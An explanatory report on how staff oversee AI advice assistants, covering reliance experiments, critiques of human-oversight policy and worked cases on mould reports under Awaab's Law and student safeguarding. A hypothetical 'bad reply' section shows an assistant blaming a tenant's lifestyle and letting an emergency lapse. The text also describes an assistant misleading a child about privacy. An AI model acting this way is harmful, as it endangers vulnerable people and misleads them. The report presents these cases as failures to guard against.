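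The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. They had collected right and wrong suggestions from language models beforehand instead of using a live chatbot. For each question, they chose the most helpful right suggestion and, where they had any wrong ones, the most plausible of those. They could set the chatbot's accuracy from 100% to 53% by changing how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21. The findings therefore don't go out of date whenever a better model appears.

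| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, and even poor ones helped on average. But the caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimates and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

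Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three quarters of the unaided group got right. On these questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the language models rarely got easy questions wrong, which left only four to measure. Across all 35 questions that had a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from the unaided group's 38%.

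When the chatbot was most accurate, caseworkers' scores stopped keeping up with its accuracy. On hard questions, caseworkers averaged only 65% even when every suggestion was correct, because they rejected some of the right answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

The multiple-choice format limits what the experiment can show about draft review. A caseworker choosing from four or five options knows that one of them is right, whereas a supervisor reading a paragraph has to notice what it leaves out. The format is also easier for chatbots. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, scored 85% on 89 of the questions when given the options and 76% on open-ended versions. Each question also included all the relevant facts about the client, which real clients rarely provide.

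Other features of the test probably made the caseworkers look worse than they are. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, so someone who doubted a suggestion had no way to check it. The wrong suggestions were unusually plausible, and only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material. An experienced Caddy supervisor who can consult the guidance should do better, but nobody has published a test of how much better.

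### Overreliance and underreliance

People rely too much on AI when they accept its wrong answers and too little when they reject its right ones, and the same person can do both. The caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its quality.

Suppose a housing officer checks 100 drafts, of which 90 are right, and accepts 70% of them regardless of quality. On average, she accepts 63 right drafts and seven wrong ones, and rejects 27 right ones and three wrong ones. If a manager tells her to trust the AI more and she accepts 90%, she will reject fewer right drafts but accept nine of the ten wrong ones. Telling her to be more suspicious has the opposite effect. Neither instruction helps her tell right drafts from wrong ones, so most general training on "trusting AI appropriately" probably won't help much.

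Rejecting a correct draft does little harm if the officer then looks up the answer, but it can seriously harm the tenant if the officer replaces the draft with her own wrong answer. In the experiment, caseworkers who rejected a correct suggestion always gave a wrong answer, because only one option was correct.

Some staff don't use the tool. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, followed 61 Los Angeles caseworkers for 14 weeks. About 65% of those with access to Nava's chatbot used it, asking an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. The answers were written well above the recommended reading level, so a client who reads poorly would still need the caseworker to simplify them.

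In the experiment, a chatbot with 96% accuracy would have scored higher on its own than the caseworkers did with its help. On these questions, giving a person the final say made a good chatbot's results worse. An organisation may therefore be right to remove the person for questions with a published answer that is the same for everyone. The case for doing so is much weaker with a real client, because part of a caseworker's job is to find out that the client's hours have been cut or that a cousin has moved in, and the test supplied all such facts in advance.

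### The argument that oversight excuses bad systems

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a broader case against relying on human checks. Green examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world calling for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that staff may use their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input, as the UK's data protection rules now do.

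Green first objects that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. People tend to defer to automated systems (automation bias). They follow wrong advice, and they fail to act when the system gives no warning. For example, an officer might approve a sound paragraph about payment plans and overlook a court date that the AI didn't flag. Training reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often make matters worse. In several parts of the US, judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

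The second objection is that, if the check doesn't work, requiring it reassures everyone that a flawed system is safe and moves the blame onto junior staff. Green's example is a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A landlord could likewise blame a housing officer for approving a bad answer when the rota allowed only thirty seconds to read it.

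Green would shift the burden to the organisation. Before adopting an algorithm, the organisation should have to justify the decision in writing, show evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm, and get approval through a public process. If staff would often have to overrule the algorithm, the organisation should improve it or stop using it.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can check those at the time, so a judge who doubts a risk score can only replace it with their own guess. But a reviewer can compare a draft about a hardship fund's rules with the published page, and checking a paragraph is usually quicker than finding it. A trial at England's Department for Education gives this reply some support. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes an assistant for specialists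 who answer regional officers' questions. The assistant couldn't give nuanced answers that depended on local circumstances, but it was very helpful in finding the relevant national guidance for an expert who knew those circumstances. However, dxw helped build the assistant, and the account gives no error rates.

Some researchers have since accepted much of Green's criticism and asked what would make a check effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on an earlier argument that a check fails unless the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For a housing officer, this means roughly that she can stop the message, can see the facts and guidance needed to judge it, is alert enough to act on her judgement, and wants to help the tenant more than she wants to clear the queue.

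*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", which is close to Green's complaint about scapegoats. The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and describes three levels of difficulty. The easiest is taking over when the AI fails, the second is detecting its errors, and the hardest is relying on it just enough for the person and the AI together to outperform either alone. Reviewing drafts requires at least the second level, and the Los Angeles caseworkers fell well short of the third when their chatbot was good.

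Gaube and colleagues also want several layers of oversight. One person corrects individual answers, another looks for patterns over weeks and can change the system, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. This answers part of Green's objection, since the person checking drafts is no longer the only safeguard. But no trial shows that organisations which adopt this framework catch more errors. Green's demand for evidence still seems right, and an organisation that relies on draft review should be able to say what share of wrong drafts its reviewers catch.

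### Designing the reviewer's task

Showing sources is the most common way to help staff check answers. Caddy gives references, and Nava's chatbot links to the original documents. Gosciak and colleagues recommend quoting the policy word for word so that staff can verify an answer, but they were still studying whether this improves accuracy. Earlier work had shown only that citations increase people's trust, which doesn't help when the answer is wrong. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice. It is probably safest to show the exact passage beside the sentence it supports, so that a reviewer can see a mismatch without opening another page.

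Reviewers can also note how they would answer the tenant's question before the software shows them the AI's draft. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, so it has better support than most of the alternatives, though none of that support comes from advice services. It also uses up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. A service could reserve it for questions about eviction or appeals, plus a random one in twenty of the rest to see how often reviewers' answers differ from the drafts.

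A manager can measure reviewers' attention by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue. The Los Angeles experiment did something similar for research, and about 37% of the caseworkers failed a separate, difficult attention check. There seems to be no published trial of planted errors as a routine control in an advice service. The drafts should be based on old questions so that no client is waiting for them, and the software must stop any that a reviewer approves from being sent. Staff should know about the practice. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so a month's figures are a better measure of the team than of any one person.

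Reviewers also need enough time, and managers may be tempted to cut it because the AI has already written the answer. In the experiment, caseworkers took about as long with a suggestion as without one (37 seconds per question compared with 38). A supervisor who checks 60 drafts an hour has one minute for each, which is barely enough to read the draft and open a source. None of the studies here varied the time reviewers had, so each service has to find its own limit, perhaps by checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors on busy days.

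Staff's power to reject a draft depends partly on the software. Caddy's reject button is as easy to press as its approve button, whereas some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff can overrule an algorithm. Green lists this requirement among measures that researchers still need to evaluate. It might prevent careless overrides, but it also makes it easier for tired staff to agree than to object. Reviewers should at least be able to reject a draft without giving a reason, and to stop all drafts on a topic after several bad ones.

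Gosciak and colleagues found little evidence in earlier research that warnings work, and a warning may also discourage people from accepting correct answers. Confidence scores may improve accuracy very little if the AI and the staff tend to make the same mistakes.

### Choosing between draft review and handover

Suppose a service gets 1,000 questions a week, a check takes three minutes, and a case that needs staff takes 15. If 100 cases need a person, staff spend 25 hours handling only those cases, or about 70 if they also check the other 900 answers. If 500 cases need a person, the totals are 125 and 150 hours. Checking every answer adds a lot of work for a landlord whose tenants mostly ask about bins, but only a fifth more for a charity where half the clients need a person.

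The extra hours spent checking help prevent missed handovers, provided that the reviewer sees the whole conversation and not just the latest question and the draft. Staff can also step in at the first sign of trouble, before the person gets angry. Takeovers at Alibaba went worst when the person was already angry. However, everyone has to wait for the check, and at night the organisation must either pay someone to approve answers or stop sending them.

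The type of case matters as well as the number. dxw found that AI drafts help most when the answer is in long documents about one subject and the person using the drafts knows enough to recognise a mistake. Green would leave decisions that need discretion to people unless research shows that an algorithm improves those decisions.

| Case | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks when the hardship fund closes | Neither | The date is public, and a check could make the student miss it |
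| A client wants to challenge a benefit decision | Draft review, with an adviser talking to the client | The rules are long but published, and the adviser can apply them to the client's circumstances |
| A debt client needs a letter confirming the advice | Draft review | Nobody is waiting on the line, and the reviewer has a model letter to compare it with |
| A tenant asks to pay arrears in instalments | Handover, with the AI finding the policy for the officer | The officer has discretion and needs to ask about income |
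| A tenant is locked out tonight | Handover at once | The tenant needs someone to get the door open |

Caddy's "approve" and "reject" buttons suit a service in which an adviser is already talking to the client. If a tenant is typing to an assistant and staff check its replies in the background, the reviewer needs a third button to take over the case. A tenant who writes "court is thurs" needs a phone call today, and a reviewer who can only approve or reject the draft can't arrange one.

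## A worked case of a tenant reporting mould

Awaab's Law gives social landlords in England, mostly councils and housing associations, fixed deadlines for dealing with dangerous hazards in tenants' homes. It is named after Awaab Ishak, who died in Rochdale in December 2020, aged two, after long exposure to mould in his home. His parents had complained repeatedly for three years, but the landlord never treated the mould, according to the government's first guidance for landlords, *Awaab's Law* (2025). The landlord later accepted that it had been wrong to make assumptions about the family's lifestyle.

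The Social Housing (Regulation) Act 2023 makes the landlord's duties part of almost every social tenancy agreement, so a tenant can sue for breach of contract as well as complain to the Housing Ombudsman. The first phase of these duties began on 27 October 2025 and covered significant damp and mould and all emergencies. The second phase took effect on 30 November 2026, as planned, according to a press release from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). MHCLG's *Social tenants get stronger protections from unsafe homes* (2026) lists the added hazards as excess cold and heat, falls, structural collapse, fire and explosions, electrical faults and poor hygiene.

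The deadlines for mould stayed the same. *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*, the government's summary page, gives these limits:

| Duty | Emergency hazard | Significant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 10 working days of becoming aware |
| Make the home safe | Within the same 24 hours | Within 5 working days of the investigation ending |
| Send the tenant a written summary | Within 3 working days of the investigation ending | The same |
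| Start work to stop the hazard coming back | Within 5 working days of the investigation ending or, if that is impossible, as soon as practicable and within 12 weeks | The same |
| If the landlord misses the deadline for making the home safe | Pay for suitable accommodation elsewhere | The same |

The time limits run from when the landlord becomes aware of a possible hazard. For a significant hazard, the first day counted is the next working day. The 24 hours for an emergency include nights and weekends.

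### How the guidance sorts mould reports

In July 2026 the ministry published separate guidance on triage, which means deciding how urgent a report is. MHCLG's *Awaab's Law* (2026) bases this decision on what a "reasonable landlord" would do. A hazard is an emergency if a reasonable landlord would make it safe within 24 hours, and significant if they would do so within 15 working days. The 15-day figure was due to replace a vaguer test of urgency on 30 November.

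The courts can hold landlords to this test, and a landlord's own budget or staff shortages don't count as excuses. The test also takes account of temporary measures. A landlord may need months to cure damp in a wall, but it can clean off the mould and lend the tenant a dehumidifier this week.

The guidance deliberately sets no thresholds for the amount of mould, because landlords are supposed to judge each household's circumstances. It gives five examples instead:

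| Mould | Household | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread, worst in the only bedroom | Pregnant tenant with respiratory symptoms | Emergency |
| Throughout the home, worst in the child's bedroom | Family whose young daughter's asthma has been affected | Emergency |
| Throughout the home | Two adults worried about their health, with no particular vulnerability | Significant |
| Severe across the kitchen ceiling and walls | Tenant who is at home for long periods because of mobility problems | Significant |
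| One patch above the shower | Three adults with no health conditions | Outside Awaab's Law |

In the second and third examples, mould has spread throughout the home. The main difference is the child's asthma, which cuts the deadline for making the home safe from 15 working days to 24 hours. An assistant that asks only about the mould will therefore misclassify some emergencies.

The general wording is broader than the examples. It describes an emergency as a case where the tenant is particularly vulnerable or already has symptoms, and it lists mobility problems and any child aged 14 or under among the things that increase vulnerability. Read literally, that could make the kitchen case an emergency. None of the examples covers a healthy eight-year-old with a mouldy bedroom. A designer can't turn this into a reliable formula, so a member of staff should choose the category, and the assistant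 should focus on finding facts that could make a case an emergency.

MHCLG suggests asking open questions about where the mould is, how long it has been there, how far it has spread, whether it stops anyone using a room, whether it has affected anyone's health, and whether the landlord should know anything else about the people in the home. Landlords should generally take reports of vulnerability at face value, and tenants don't have to provide medical evidence.

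### The message and the handover

Suppose a housing association tenant opens her landlord's chat at 3.10pm on a Friday and types, "black mould round the bedroom window again, its gone behind the bed now. can someone come but not mornings, im up most nights with my little ones chest".

She mentions the child only to explain why mornings are difficult. The assistant would normally collect the facts of a mould report and pass them on, but this remark might make it an emergency. Searching for words such as "asthma" and "inhaler" would miss it. A language model given the whole message and the guidance's description of an emergency is more likely to catch it.

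The assistant replies: "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting. I'm an automated assistant, and you can ask for a member of staff at any time. You mentioned your little one's chest. Has the mould affected their breathing, or anyone else's health?"

She answers, "hes 4, got asthma, been on the blue inhaler loads this week".

The assistant now stops collecting facts. The tenant hasn't said how long the mould has been there or sent a photo, but someone needs to look at the case today either way. The assistant alerts the duty officer and writes: "If he's struggling to breathe or his inhaler isn't helping, call 999 now. For other medical advice, ring NHS 111. I've sent your report to our duty officer as a possible emergency because of his asthma, and she should ring you by 3.40pm. Is it all right to use the number on your account?"

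The assistant could reasonably have alerted the officer after the first message. Asking one question first takes about a minute and lets the assistant tell the officer that the child has asthma, but the handover shouldn't depend on an answer. If the tenant had put her phone down to look after her son, the assistant should still have handed the case over within a few minutes.

The assistant must not tell the tenant that the mould comes from drying clothes indoors or keeping the windows shut. The 2025 *Awaab's Law* guidance calls it unacceptable for landlords to assume that a tenant's "lifestyle" caused the problem, and points out that cooking, washing and drying laundry unavoidably produce moisture. Even a friendly list of tips on condensation implies that she is at fault. The landlord must still explain how to stay safe while she waits, so the approved text should separate safety advice from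 theories about the cause.

The assistant also shouldn't ask for a doctor's letter, tell her the mould isn't serious enough for Awaab's Law, or promise a repair "within 15 working days". That promise would put the case in the wrong category before anyone had assessed it.

The duty officer receives this record:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| First message | Friday, 3.10pm |
| Deadline if this is an emergency | Home safe by Saturday, 3.10pm |
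| Her own words | "im up most nights with my little ones chest" and "hes 4, got asthma, been on the blue inhaler loads this week" |
| The mould | Round the bedroom window and behind the bed |
| Not yet known | How long it has been there, whether it is in other rooms, and where the child sleeps |
| Already on file | Contractor cleaned mould in the same bedroom in March |
| What the assistant told her | Possible emergency, call by 3.40pm, when to use 999 and 111 |
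| Contact | By phone, with no morning visits if possible |
| For the officer to decide | Whether this is an emergency hazard |

The March entry matters because the law judges a landlord by what it knows, or reasonably ought to know, about the tenant's health and circumstances. The landlord therefore has good reason to record the boy's asthma with the repair history, not just whatever adjustments the family needs. Only staff who deal with hazards should see the asthma record.

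The officer accepts the case at 3.20pm and rings the tenant. She learns that the boy sleeps in the affected room, decides that this is an emergency, and offers a visit. Landlords may investigate remotely from photos or video if these show enough, but a tenant can insist on a visit. If the tenant asks for a visit after a remote investigation of a possible significant hazard, the landlord gets another 10 working days, so it is better to offer the choice at the start.

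A contractor arrives at 6.30pm, cleans off the mould and leaves a dehumidifier. Someone competent has to confirm that this makes the room safe for a child with asthma. If the room can't be made safe by 3.10pm on Saturday, the landlord must offer the family somewhere else to stay.

The mould has come back once, so cleaning it again won't be enough. If the investigation ends that evening, the written summary is due by Wednesday, unless the landlord has finished all the work by then. Work on the cause should normally start by the following Friday, and the officer should keep the case until that work is complete. If the tenant later writes that her son's cough is worse, the assistant must not reply that the repair is already in the system. If his health gets worse, that can be a "material change", which starts a new investigation with new deadlines.

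In the Housing Ombudsman's first decisions on Awaab's Law, landlords often lost track of such cases. *Awaab's Law insight report* (Smith, 2026) found that the landlord couldn't show it had met the applicable requirements in 78% of cases, and that only 7% of cases met all of them. These figures don't measure landlords' performance in general, because people go to the Ombudsman when something has gone wrong. But poor records and the lack of a clear case owner contributed to the failings, and a good handover can fix both.

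Sending every mention of a child to the duty officer could overwhelm her. Inside Housing's *Awaab's Law* reports that one association, Plus Dane, had 570 open cases under the law in late November and had identified 12 significant hazards since April. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most reports turn out to be less serious. One solution is to interrupt the duty officer only for symptoms, pregnancy or a serious health condition, and have someone read the other reports involving children the same day.

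### The same message with a bad reply

Suppose the assistant answers the first message differently: "Mould is often caused by condensation. Try opening the windows and drying clothes outside. To report a repair, please upload a photo."

The tenant writes, "ok will try when hes asleep thanks". Her son goes to bed late and she forgets the photo. After 30 minutes the software closes the chat without creating a repair. The chat counts towards the containment rate, and her "thanks" might even count as satisfaction. On Monday at 9.40am, after another bad weekend, she rings the office. The person who answers asks about the boy's health and sends a contractor.

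| | Good exchange | Bad exchange |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Friday, 3.10pm | Friday, 3.10pm |
| Staff know about the case | Friday, 3.20pm | Monday, 9.40am |
| Contractor arrives | Friday, 6.30pm | Monday, 2pm |
| Time from message to visit | 3 hours 20 minutes | 70 hours 50 minutes |

Because of the bad reply, the boy waits 67 and a half hours longer, including three more nights in the mouldy room. If the deadline for making the room safe is counted from his mother's first message, the contractor arrives almost 47 hours late.

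A confidence threshold might not have prevented this, because the tips could match the landlord's approved text on condensation perfectly. Asking for a photo first made things worse, because the tenant had already given enough information for staff to act.

If the assistant had logged the repair as a significant hazard rather than an emergency, the contractor could have come three weeks later, on a Friday, and the landlord's software would still have shown every deadline as met. An inspector who discovered the asthma partway through would have had to switch to the emergency timetable. Under the 2025 *Awaab's Law* guidance, that timetable starts when the landlord uncovers the possible emergency, so the landlord might argue that it was never late. That argument would be weak if the tenant had already described her son's illness in the chat. According to the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaints involving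 Awaab's Law landlord expectations*, investigators look at what the landlord "knew or ought to have known", and at its call records, emails and system notes. They would presumably ask for the chat log too.

### Whether a message to the assistant makes the landlord aware

These calculations assume that the landlord became aware at 3.10pm on Friday, when only software had processed the message. The 2025 *Awaab's Law* guidance gives examples of how a landlord becomes aware, such as a tenant reporting an issue, a neighbour or solicitor reporting it for them, or staff noticing something on a visit. It doesn't list a message to an AI assistant.

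In the guidance's other examples, a landlord is aware of mould as soon as a tenant mentions it to a maintenance officer who works for the landlord, and the landlord is responsible for getting the report to the right team. Telling a managing agent or another council department is also likely to count. With an independent contractor, it probably depends on whether the contractor is legally acting as the landlord's agent. This guidance applied until 29 November 2026 and a new version has replaced it, so landlords should check the current wording.

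The rest is inference. A tenant who reports mould through the chat on her landlord's website is reporting it to her landlord, so the landlord probably becomes aware of it when the message arrives. The housing charity Shelter notes that some landlords ask tenants to report problems through an online form or app. A landlord that invites reports through a chat could hardly claim not to know what tenants had written there. The Air Canada tribunal took a similar view when it held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answers.

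The best counterargument is that, under the 2025 guidance, a damp sensor's automatic warning of possible future damp does not by itself make the landlord aware of a hazard. This might suggest that a person has to see the data first. But the reason given in the guidance is that a projected risk isn't the same as actual mould, and this tenant was describing mould that was already there. A landlord might also argue that only the supplier received the message, but this seems unlikely to work if the chat carries the landlord's name.

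No court seems to have ruled on this yet. A landlord should count the time for repairs from the tenant's first message, because the only consequence of starting too early is a faster repair. A landlord that took all reasonable steps to comply has a legal defence, but it would struggle to use this if it had never tested whether its assistant passed emergencies on to staff.

### Renters who want a person

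Some tenants would rather not deal with software at all, like the renter in Bisaha's NPR report of September 2026. In a survey of about 300 North American renters who had made a maintenance request in the previous year, 82% preferred to deal with a human first, according to Multifamily Executive's *HappyCo Study Reveals Where AI Helps—and Falls Short—in Maintenance*. HappyCo, a property software company, commissioned the research, so the choice of questions may reflect what the company sells.

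Futurism, retelling a 2024 New York Times report, quotes a flat-hunter who felt that full automation meant the company didn't "care enough to have a real person talk to me". It also describes a chatbot that answered a complaint about leaking plumbing with a video on finding the shut-off valve. The video could have limited the damage until a plumber came, but on its own it left the repair to the tenant.

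If the tenant with mould asks to speak to a person, she shouldn't have to wait in a phone queue before anyone records the hazard. The assistant can pass on her first message while she waits.

### Private renters and American tenants

Awaab's Law doesn't yet protect private renters. The government is consulting on extending it to them and some other groups, including people in supported housing. Law360's *Awaab's Law Faces Hurdles In Private Rental Rollout* reports lawyers' doubts about applying rules designed for large social landlords to a market of mostly small landlords.

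Private landlords in England must still carry out certain repairs and keep homes fit to live in, but the law sets no comparable timetable. MHCLG points out that these older duties don't consider occupiers' circumstances, so the boy's asthma would have less legal effect. His health would be at just as much risk, so the assistant should make the same handover, but it shouldn't tell his mother that she has a legal right to a visit within 24 hours. It should also tell her that she can ask the council to inspect. Councils must take enforcement action over the most serious hazards.

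In a private tenancy, the assistant may be run by a letting agent who needs the owner's permission to spend money. The handover then has to reach someone who can authorise an emergency repair on a Friday night. *'Rule-breaking' letting agents leave renters waiting for repairs* (Geraghty, 2026) covered a Citizens Advice warning about agents who fail to act on hazards. The article's headline figure was that two thirds of renters had been left waiting for emergency repairs.

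In the US, no federal law gives all tenants a timetable like this one. Most states require landlords to keep rented homes habitable, but the time allowed for repairs depends on the state and sometimes the city, so an assistant that covers several states needs separate approved text for each. The child's asthma, if severe, could also be a disability under the Fair Housing Act. If his mother asks whether they can move to another flat until the mould has gone, she may be requesting a reasonable accommodation, and the assistant should send staff that request as well as the repair request.

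## A worked case of a student who needs adjustments or is in distress

A college's assistant may be talking to a child, and staff sometimes have to act on what a child writes even if the child asks them not to. Missing a deadline can also do more harm in education than in housing, because a landlord can still do a late repair, but a student who misses an exam may have to repeat the year or leave the course.

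The three messages below are invented, as are the response times. The messages are set in England and come from a 20-year-old university student, a 17-year-old at a sixth-form college, and the mother of a primary school pupil.

| Message | Route | Question the assistant asks | Who receives the case | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 8.15pm: "crohns is really bad again, can i get an extension for tuesdays exam" | Hand over at once | Do you want to sit the exam on Tuesday with changes, such as rest breaks, or take it on a later date? | Disability adviser | Accepted by 9.30am on Monday, decision by noon |
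| Thursday, 9.40pm: "how do i drop out. do i have to do the form properly, wont matter after this week" | Hand over at once | Are you safe right now? | Safeguarding lead or deputy on call | Phone call within 10 minutes |
| Monday, 1.10pm: "how do i get proper support for my daughter, shes 8 and autistic and school keep ringing me to fetch her at lunch" | Collect the facts and pass them on | How often has the school asked you to collect her this month? | Special educational needs coordinator | Phone call by the end of Tuesday |

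### The exam on Tuesday

A student who asks for an exam "extension" could mean extra time in the exam room or a later date. If the assistant guesses which she means, it may accurately quote a rule that the university doesn't extend exams. She could then give up, even though the university has to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students and staff may be able to move her exam.

A request for more time on an essay can usually wait, but this one leaves staff a single working day, so the assistant should assign it to a named adviser on Sunday night. If the adviser hasn't accepted it by 9.30am, the software should alert the exams manager.

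The assistant also has to tell her, "Your exam is still on Tuesday unless the university confirms a change." Otherwise, she might take "request sent" to mean "request approved", stay at home and get no marks. If the university has a cut-off for such requests, it should count her message as the request, so that she doesn't lose out because the office was closed.

The assistant shouldn't demand a doctor's letter on a Sunday night, especially since the adviser may already have one. The adviser needs to know about the student's Crohn's disease, but the exams office only needs to know about the rest breaks or the new date.

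### Trials of student assistants with staff behind them

Georgia State University in Atlanta ran the best-known early trial of an assistant that helps students meet deadlines. In 2016 it introduced Pounce, a texting assistant built by AdmitHub, to reduce "summer melt", in which people accept a college place but never enrol. Pounce texted students about unfinished tasks, such as financial aid forms, and answered questions from a bank of prepared replies. When it couldn't answer a question, it emailed the question to admissions staff. Their answers went back to the student by text and then into the bank, which grew from about 250 answers to more than 1,000.

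Researchers randomly assigned 7,489 admitted students to Pounce or the usual service. Among the 1,948 who had already committed to Georgia State, Pounce raised enrolment by 3.3 percentage points, from 84.6%. It made no clear difference to the others, many of whom were probably going elsewhere.

Fewer than 1% of the 50,000 or more messages that students sent needed staff, according to Campus Technology's *Using AI Chatbots to Freeze ‘Summer Melt’ in Higher Ed* (2017). Averages published later put the share nearer 1.4%. But 13.5% of the students sent at least one such message, so a college that planned its service around the share of messages could badly underestimate how many students depend on staff. The chatbot, Pounce, forwarded the questions it couldn't answer, so neither figure includes messages that it answered but should have handed over. For example, it could have answered "how do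 i drop out" with a link to the form.

Later trials had mixed results. The US Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse found no statistically significant effect on enrolment in a chatbot trial with 4,442 students (*WWC review of this study*, 2021). *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to text-based nudging* (Page, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) reports two more trials, with 13,657 and 11,561 students, which found that texts worked best for separate administrative tasks, such as filing a financial aid form.

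Georgia State has since tried a chatbot inside individual courses. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,483 students who took online courses in government or microeconomics between 2021 and 2023. The chatbot texted half of them two or three times a week and answered questions with the closest match from its prepared replies. When the match was poor, a teaching assistant answered instead. The teaching assistant also reviewed all the chatbot's replies every day and watched the messages closely for two hours after each round of texts, when most students replied.

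The chatbot raised the share of students earning an A or B by four percentage points, from 61%. Across both courses, it didn't significantly reduce the share who dropped out, withdrew or got a D or F. In an earlier pilot, it often mistook questions about course deadlines for questions about university deadlines, a dangerous error for a student with an exam on Tuesday. The teaching assistant fixed this by adding many more course-specific answers.

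A daily review suits questions about homework, but it would be far too slow for the student who wrote on Thursday night. In the UK mathematics trial, tutors saw every message before the pupil did, which is safer but takes much more staff time. None of the Georgia State trials tested the human backup separately, so the gains may have come mainly from the reminders. Unlike most new assistants, the chatbot in the courses also didn't generate its own text.

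Meyer and colleagues compared students by sex, race, income and family education, but apparently not by disability. The Pounce results don't cover disabled students separately either, so it is unclear whether these assistants helped disabled students as much as others, or how often the assistants failed to recognise a request for an adjustment.

### The student who wants to leave

The 17-year-old who wrote "wont matter after this week" may have a job lined up, or she may be thinking of suicide. Software is unreliable at interpreting such hints, and the assistant shouldn't wait for a clearer one. It replies:

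"If you're in danger or might hurt yourself, call 999 now. Are you safe right now? This chat is automated. It has alerted Ms Rowe from the college's safeguarding team, who should ring you by 9.50pm. You don't have to decide anything about your course tonight, and asking about leaving doesn't affect your place."

In English schools and colleges, this message should go to the designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff responsible for child protection, or a deputy, rather than to the office that processes withdrawals. Schools and colleges must have regard to the Department for Education's statutory guidance, *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), which took effect on 1 September and covers everyone under 18. Under this guidance, staff should act immediately on any concern about a child's welfare and shouldn't assume that a colleague will. The lead or a deputy should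 always be available, but if neither is, staff shouldn't delay and can go to a senior manager or the council's children's social care team.

Some schools asked whether this duty to provide cover extends beyond normal hours. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* left the details to schools, as long as there is a "clear, reliable, and known arrangement" whenever the lead is unavailable. According to Mowbray Education's *Safeguarding Children Safe in Education September 2026* (2026), a summary for schools, the new guidance suggests a confidential shared mailbox. A mailbox helps when the lead is ill during the day, but not at 9.40pm if nobody opens it until morning. A college that invites teenagers to write at night should have someone on call then. If it doesn't, the assistant can direct the student to the mental health option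 on NHS 111.

Ms Rowe may find out that the student has an apprenticeship starting on Monday, in which case staff can help her leave. If the student is in distress, the college should keep her place open until she is well enough to decide. A 19-year-old who sent the same message would need a call just as quickly, probably from the wellbeing team, but staff would normally ask for her agreement before contacting her parents.

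### Why the assistant can't promise a child secrecy

Suppose the 17-year-old replies, "im ok. please dont tell my mum". The assistant should write: "The college can't promise to keep this secret, because someone may need to help keep you safe. Ms Rowe will only involve people who need to know. You can tell her why you're worried about your mum finding out."

The Department for Education tells staff never to promise a child that they won't tell anyone about a report of abuse, since keeping the secret may not be in the child's best interests. Staff should still limit who hears about it, for example to the safeguarding lead and children's social care. An assistant is in an even worse position to promise secrecy, because it can't control who reads the chat log. Data protection law doesn't prevent staff from sharing information to keep a child safe.

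A broken promise could also stop the child from confiding in anyone again. *Worried about a child*, from the children's charity NSPCC, explains that children often fear what will happen if they speak out, and that some wait a long time or never do. Her request may itself be important, because a student who is afraid of her mother may be in danger at home. The safeguarding lead has to consider whether telling a parent would put a child at more risk, so the software shouldn't notify parents automatically.

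Secrecy and careless questions can both harm a police investigation. Luton Adults Handbook's *Safeguarding children* tells workers not to question a child who discloses abuse or to promise the child absolute confidentiality, especially in cases of sexual abuse. The assistant should ask whether the student is safe right now, because staff need to know that to decide what to do first, but it shouldn't ask who hurt her or how.

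Some children will say nothing if they know that staff may read the chat. The best response is still to tell them before they disclose anything, with a notice beside the box where they type, and to offer an alternative. In the UK, a child can ring Childline, which keeps calls confidential unless someone is in serious danger. A child who believed the chat was private might disclose more, but an assistant that allowed that belief would be misleading the child.

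### England's standards for AI products used by pupils

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out safety standards for products used in schools and colleges, last updated in January 2026. Schools Week's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* describes them as non-statutory, so a college can't assume that every supplier meets them.

Under the standards, products for learners should detect signs of distress, including mentions of suicide, references to conditions such as depression, bursts of use at night, and phrases such as "no one will help". Depending on the signs, the product should point the learner to support or alert the safeguarding lead. It should always direct a distressed learner to human help and avoid any language that suggests secrecy.

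To prevent a common failure, the supplier must make the school enter the safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and confirm them before switching the product on. The product must then send high-risk alerts to the lead within an agreed time. The school should also check the details whenever the lead changes, and make sure that alerts reach whoever is covering for the lead.

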